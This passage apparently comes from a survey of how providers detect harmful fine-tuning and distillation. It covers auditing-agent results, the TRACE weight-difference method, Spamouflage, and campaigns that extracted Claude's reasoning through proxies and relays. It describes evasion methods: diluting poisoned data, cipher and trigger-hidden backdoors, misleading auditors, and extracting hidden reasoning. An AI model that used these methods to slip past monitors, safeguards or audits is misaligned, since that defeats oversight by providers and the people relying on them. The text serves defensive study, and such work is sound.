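Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built a diluted test file by adding 10 harmful examples to 990 from HelpSteer, a public dataset of ordinary requests and answers. OpenAI's moderation tool flags 10.75% of HelpSteer, including a reflection on death. That is over a hundred times the rate assumed in the table, so a cap based on typical files would reject HelpSteer even without the harmful examples.

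None of the flagged examples were among the 10 harmful ones, so no cap on these flags could have detected the attack. Researchers have repeatedly gotten datasets with harmful shares this low past providers' screening.

### Reviewing the most suspicious examples

The provider can also send the highest-scoring examples to a reviewer instead of rejecting the file automatically. A clean file then takes some review time but isn't wrongly rejected. This works only if the ranking puts the harmful examples near the top. In the HelpSteer file, a reviewer working through the moderation tool's flags would have read about 100 harmless passages and none of the harmful examples.

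Egler and colleagues had more success when they gave Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model, 100 examples at a time and asked it to copy out any that might override a model's safeguards during training. Another call combined the results into a summary. This helped detect the attack that the moderation tool had missed. The moderation tool checks whether a text is harmful to read, but the provider needs to know what a model would learn from it.

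Screening a dataset in chunks also limits dilution but causes more false alarms in large files, as chunking did for safety classifiers on long inputs.

### Auditing agents

These summaries were one of the tools that Egler and colleagues gave to an *auditing agent*, a language model that investigates a fine-tuning job and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could also read individual training examples, question the original and fine-tuned versions of the model, and run code. It could send the model 330 standard harmful requests, either as written or adapted to something it had noticed in the data, such as an unusual instruction.

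The test covered eight harmful fine-tuned models and five benign ones. For each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones. The table shows the share of harmful audits flagged at three false-positive rates per benign audit:

| Tools available to the agent | 0% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
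| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training examples only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Examples, questions, adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Examples, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Examples, questions, adapted requests, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

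The best result at a 1% false-positive rate is 56.2%. At that threshold the agent caught each of the eight attacks in at least some audits.

The results in the first two columns are not robust, because a 1% rate means one false alarm in 100 audits, and those audits cover only five datasets. The drop to 4.2% in the second-to-last row is probably due to a few benign audits with very high scores, since the last four rows differ little at a 5% rate.

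Some of the false alarms had a basis in the model's behavior. A model trained on Kashmiri text, for example, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent. Egler and colleagues also point out that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a benign model.

If one job in 1,000 were harmful, only about 5% of the jobs the agent flagged would be harmful, even if its false-positive rate really were 1%. That might be acceptable for choosing which jobs a person should review, but not for blocking customers automatically.

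Combining several audits caught more harmful jobs than using one. In one design, ten agents audited the same job, and another agent read their reports and investigated further. When the agents could only read training examples and question the models, this design caught 49.4% of harmful jobs without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. A single audit with these tools cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so a provider could afford several per job.

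An attacker could write text that misleads the agent, just as one could mislead a model that reviews an account's full history. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their agent and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### What reading the data and testing the model each miss

Some harmful models behave normally unless a request has the form they learned in training. In one of the audits, the harmful training examples were in a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from three of them and sent an encoded request for bomb-making instructions to the original model and the fine-tuned one. The original model didn't understand it, but the fine-tuned model answered. Standard requests in plain English would not have revealed this, and the agent could write the encoded request only because it had read the data.

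An attacker can't dilute a test of the trained model with benign questions, because the provider chooses the questions. But the attacker can confine the harmful behaviour to requests that the provider is unlikely to try, so the model's pass rate on ordinary requests will look good.

Fine-tuning examples can also look innocent but have a harmful effect. Stanford HAI reports that fine-tuning on several popular benign datasets weakened models' safeguards, though less than fine-tuning on harmful ones did. Reading such a dataset wouldn't reveal a problem, because nobody put anything harmful in it, but testing the model might.

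In a more extreme case, Draganov and colleagues' word-frequency filters and language-model judges flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. Dilution can't explain the low detection rate, since every example in those files was poisoned. Directly questioning the trained models raised suspicion in every evaluation, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

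### Looking for evidence in the trained model

Two studies from October 2026 look for evidence of poisoning without reading the training data, so their methods would also help someone who downloads a model that a stranger has fine-tuned. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an auditor that tries to find which task the attacker poisoned by comparing the next-word probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models on a list of candidate tasks. The method assumes that the poisoned task is on the list.

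Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, don't run the model at all. Their method, TRACE, subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and compares the difference, u, with differences produced by known datasets:

u ≈ aμ_H + bμ_N, score = a/(a + b).

Here μ_H is the average change from harmful training, μ_N is the average change from harmless training, and a and b are the non-negative numbers that fit best. A score near 1 means the change looks like one from harmful training.

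TRACE had an average AUC of 0.995 on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters when 5% of the training data was harmful. It was also good at distinguishing models trained to answer harmful requests from models trained to refuse the same ones. Bao and colleagues don't give recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which a provider would need to set a threshold.

The score follows the harmful share much more closely than the number of harmful examples. This doesn't contradict the results of Souly and colleagues, because Bao and colleagues trained for 100 steps regardless of dataset size. At a 10% share, their training used harmful examples about 160 times, whether the file had 50 examples or 200. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs used each example once, so padding the dataset lengthened training without reducing the model's exposure to harmful examples.

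A score that tracks the share of harmful examples has the same weakness as the mean, since adding benign examples lowers it. If 100 harmful examples are enough for an attack in a file of 100,000, their share is 0.1%, well below the 5% at which TRACE did so well.

TRACE also did badly on models with a backdoor trigger. Souly and colleagues found that the share of poisoned data hardly matters for this kind of attack. TRACE's AUC was 0.232, so it usually gave the poisoned models lower scores than the clean ones. Adding reference models with the same kind of backdoor raised the AUC to 0.721, but a provider could do this only if it knew what kind of backdoor to expect.

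## Reports from deployed services

Companies that run online services face attackers who choose the benign content they hide harmful items in, and who change it when it fails. The companies' published reports usually describe the scale of an operation and some of the evidence that linked its accounts.

### Spamouflage

Spamouflage is a network of social media accounts that mixes political posts favourable to the Chinese government with large amounts of unrelated material. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, coined the name from "spam" and "camouflage". *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests* (Nimmo, Eib and Tamora, 2019) describes accounts on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook that attacked the exiled billionaire Guo Wengui and, later, protesters in Hong Kong. Between these posts, the accounts shared clips of cats and dancing, landscape photographs and life advice.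 On one Facebook page, two of the last three posts were cooking recipes and the other was a video praising Hong Kong's police.

The investigators found the network by starting from a single YouTube channel, Rumor Shredder, which kept appearing in a collection of tweets that Twitter had linked to the Chinese state. They then searched all three platforms for the titles and URLs of its videos. Because the search matched individual posts rather than judging each account's mixture, it found the political posts however many cat videos surrounded them, much as a hash lookup finds a known image in a large upload.

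The padding itself also helped expose accounts. Some pairs of accounts posted the same mixture of spam and politics in the same order. Unrelated users rarely post the same long sequence of harmless items, even though a single item, such as a cat video, is not evidence by itself. Four YouTube accounts had posted a faulty copy of a video that stopped after two seconds.

Many accounts were probably hijacked or bought, which gave them a long benign history. That history would dilute any measure averaged over the account's lifetime, but it made the change of ownership easier to see. One YouTube channel had about 796,000 views, nearly all from episodes of a 1970s British comedy. It posted nothing for more than two years, then returned in June 2019 with a video about Hong Kong's extradition law. Several Facebook accounts that had posted in Bengali switched to Chinese that spring.

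Nimmo and colleagues found over 120 accounts and pages on Facebook that reacted to one another's posts and reached almost nobody else. They inferred from the pattern that the spam clips were meant as camouflage. But many of the accounts looked like commercial spam accounts, which might have posted such clips anyway.

The Spamouflage network survived repeated takedowns. In its fourth report on Spamouflage, Graphika found that the network had rebuilt itself and for the first time reached a measurable audience, including influencers in Latin America, Pakistan and Britain. In August 2023, Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 pages, 15 groups and 15 Instagram accounts, according to The Hill's *Meta says it disrupted ‘largest known cross-platform’ China-linked disinformation campaign*. Meta traced the operation across more than 50 platforms and forums and linked it to Chinese law enforcement,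 whereas Graphika had concluded in 2019 that the network was probably not state-backed.

Meta also found that the operators worked in different parts of China but appeared to get their internet access and content from a central source, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Adding benign posts doesn't hide a shared internet connection. OpenAI used similar evidence to link two groups of accounts on X. Accounts from both groups had quoted the same post within a few hours, and every account that quoted it was recently created and had few or no followers.

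### Distillation campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese AI companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). An exchange is a request and its answer. The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of under 700 exchanges each.

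Much of the access came through proxy services, which resell Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. In Khilar's experiments, an attacker who made half the queries padding had to send twice as many queries. Dilution across accounts is cheaper because the reseller's customers write the padding and pay for it.

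Anthropic says the campaigns' volume, structure and focus differed from normal use. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. A single copy looks harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their services.

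The campaigns in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, differ greatly in how much each account sent:

| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million in a day | over 3,500 | about 850 |
| Zhipu, reasoning "cleaner" | 770,609 in 10 days | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 in 20 days | over 1,500 | about 13 |
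| Moonshot relay | almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | about 6 |

(The Zhipu average assumes that all of these exchanges went through the 273 accounts.)

### The fixed prompt and the relay

Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Its software inserted the same prompt into each request. The prompt made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering. Alibaba used the transcripts to train its Qwen models.

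Anthropic does not say that it discovered the campaign through the prompt, but requests that share a fixed prompt are very easy to link. Once an investigator knows the text, a simple search finds every request that contains it, whatever share of the traffic is harmful and even if the accounts have nothing else in common. At 850 requests a day, the accounts were also busy enough to attract attention individually.

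The Moonshot relay had neither weakness. Customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model sent ordinary requests, which Moonshot silently forwarded to Claude. Moonshot returned Claude's answers to the customers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Over ten days, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

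Real people wrote these requests because they wanted the answers, so the requests shared no common template and didn't over-represent any topic for training purposes. If the relayed requests match ordinary traffic closely enough, no test on the queries alone can tell them apart. The accounts averaged about six requests a day, close to the rate in Khilar's laboratory campaigns, where each account sent just under five. A few accounts could have been much busier than the average.

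Anthropic does not say what exposed the relay. It may have been the next stage, in which Moonshot tried to recover the hidden reasoning behind Claude's answers. Claude normally returns only a coded reference to its full reasoning. Moonshot saved these references and got Claude to expand them in new sessions. Ordinary customers have little reason to do that, so this step may be detectable even if the relayed questions are not. Shared payment details, network addresses or request timing could also have linked the accounts.

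Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, about 80 times as many as in the ten-day relay. Relays may not be rare, though, because they are the traffic a provider is most likely to miss.

A company can distil a model without sending it any suspicious traffic by buying records of other people's exchanges with it. SenseTime bought transcripts of exchanges with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them from users of third-party applications and routing services. Anthropic could not have detected the distillation by examining the requests, because the people who sent them were not trying to train a model.

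### One account, many people

Reselling also dilutes the history of a single account. In its biology cases, Anthropic describes an account through which over a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. Anthropic's biological classifiers did not block the work, because the research had legitimate uses as well as dangerous ones.

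A reviewer reading the account's whole history would have to find that hour among everyone else's messages, and would be wrong to treat the history as evidence of one person's intentions. The account's logins linked it to known abuse, because they came through proxies shared with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Cisco Talos read prompt logs from the computers of criminals who used AI coding assistants. The criminals used decomposition, which needs no benign padding. They divided their projects among sessions and files until no single request looked harmful.

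### The October 2026 defences

By October, Anthropic was concentrating on making distillation less rewarding. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The measure, quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), is the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, so it excludes final answers. Anthropic can also count only the tokens taken by distillers it has recognised, so undetected campaigns would be missing from the counts both before and after the change.

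The fullest description of the methods outside Anthropic is by 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. It lists three layers:

- Restrictions on access to reasoning. API accounts (those that connect through software) created after August 31, 2026 cannot edit the conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning, which attackers had done to make Claude reveal it. Older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones.
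- A two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. It has caught requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or to write it between tags.
- Higher costs for repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for blocked requests when the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

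Repeated attempts matter because distillers experiment too. In September, Anthropic described a company that sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to extract a model's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

None of these layers depends on detecting that a group of accounts belongs together. The classifier checks each request for an extraction attempt, so mixing such requests with ordinary customers' requests does not directly help the attacker. The same design can miss a relay that collects only answers. The reported reduction of 90 to 99% is therefore weak evidence about how well Anthropic can detect diluted traffic.

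Restricting access to a model's reasoning also only partly reduces what a distiller can gain from it. In a test by Anthropic, reported by 许, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that such tests stop too early. They found that after reinforcement learning (further training by trial and error), student models trained on data easily obtained from current services improved their reasoning as much as those trained on full hidden reasoning.

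OpenAI got a different result in its own research. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that students trained on exact reasoning still outperformed those trained on summaries after light reinforcement learning. The difference may be due to the amount of further training or to the tasks, which were in coding and defensive security in OpenAI's research. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences which judge a batch of queries together could work better, but dilution would be a problem for those defences too.

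### Enforcement at other companies

OpenAI also disrupted a distillation campaign against its models in 2026. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing their protected reasoning, without breaking any encryption or entering a database. Google has reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. That is less than a thousandth of the number in Alibaba's campaign.

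OpenAI has also restricted access to reasoning. Its service now drops the reasoning that followed a message if a user edits that message, and it uses classifiers to check the text that a model sends to outside tools. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, one type of extraction attack succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's testers chose these attacks, so the rates can't be compared with Anthropic's figure for tokens taken from a live service.

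When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, and some accounts in that pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of proxy accounts before banning them, because it prefers to act against the whole organisation. Waiting lets investigators find more of the network, but it also gives the distiller more time to collect data. Anthropic can sometimes act faster against extraction attacks, and it banned some accounts less than two hours after their attacks began, according to 许.

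### Costs for legitimate customers

A false-positive rate below 0.1% still affects many people on a large service. If the rate is per request, the classifier could block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. A customer whose software sends 1,000 requests for one job would have up to a 63% chance of at least one wrong block if errors were independent. But the errors probably fall mostly on customers whose requests resemble extraction, such as developers who ask a model to explain its work in a fixed format.

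According to 许, Anthropic acknowledges some of these drawbacks. Some developers have to update their software because of the new restrictions, and customers pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. Anthropic also says it has given up "meaningful" revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. A provider therefore has a financial reason to overlook distillation, and doing so might also reduce the number of legitimate customers it bans.

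O’Shei objects to hiding reasoning at all. Customers pay for reasoning tokens, and the reasoning may be where a company that runs AI agents first sees that an agent has stopped following instructions. Hiding the reasoning from distillers also hides it from the customer who needs to stop the agent.

Banning accounts can harm people who did nothing wrong. Proxy services often use stolen credentials, so a ban may cut off the company whose credentials were stolen. Anthropic can instead ask the holder of a suspicious account to verify their identity, and it bans only those who fail to do so. A wrongly flagged customer can then keep the account, but must give Anthropic more personal information. In its February and September reports on distillation, Anthropic does not say how many customers it flagged by mistake or how many appeals succeeded.

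### The price in privacy

To detect a pattern across accounts, a provider has to keep and compare requests from customers it does not suspect. In the biology section of its September report, Anthropic calls data retention necessary for identifying misuse. It also reports that some users associated with state institutions evaded its controls by abusing arrangements under which it keeps no data. Stricter retention would prevent this but reduce the privacy of customers who chose those arrangements for good reasons.

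Relays also bring in requests from people who never chose the provider. While investigating DeepSeek, Anthropic saw working credentials for a Russian government database, which an IT worker had entered into what appeared to be a DeepSeek model. In the Moonshot relay, one user submitted surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Conversations that Xiaomi replayed through Claude contained the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of Xiaomi users. These requests were the benign content in the traffic, and investigators had to read some of them to establish what the relays were doing.

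Sharing evidence between companies would make it easier to link accounts, but it could also spread information about customers further. In September 2026, three US agencies recommended that providers share intelligence on distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Sharing a fixed prompt or a network address would reveal much less about customers than sharing their conversations, but would be less useful for detecting a relay of ordinary questions.

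### What operators publish

Operators can describe only the campaigns they have caught, so their reports probably over-represent campaigns with fixed prompts, synchronised traffic or shared payment cards. The rise from 16 million exchanges in February to 151 million from Alibaba alone in September could mean that distillation grew, that Anthropic became better at finding it, or both.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it found, not typical misuse. It has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, and in February it argued that distillation strengthens the case for the export controls it supports. China's commerce ministry said similar accusations by the US government lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj,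 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models. Policymakers can't work that out from the number of exchanges, which doesn't measure how much a competitor's model improved.

Outsiders can check some of these reports more easily than others. Graphika published screenshots and archived links, so a reader could compare the posts of two suspicious accounts. Anthropic based much of its attribution on private technical data, which it can't release in full without exposing customers and helping distillers avoid detection.

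The reports would be much more informative if they included error rates for linking accounts. Suppose a service has 10 million legitimate accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones. A method that catches every fraudulent account but wrongly links 0.1% of the legitimate ones to a campaign would flag 34,000 accounts, 29% of them legitimate. If it wrongly linked only 0.001%, that share would be about 0.4%. Anthropic's published figure of less than 0.1% is for the classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and its February and September reports give no such rate for the methods that link accounts.
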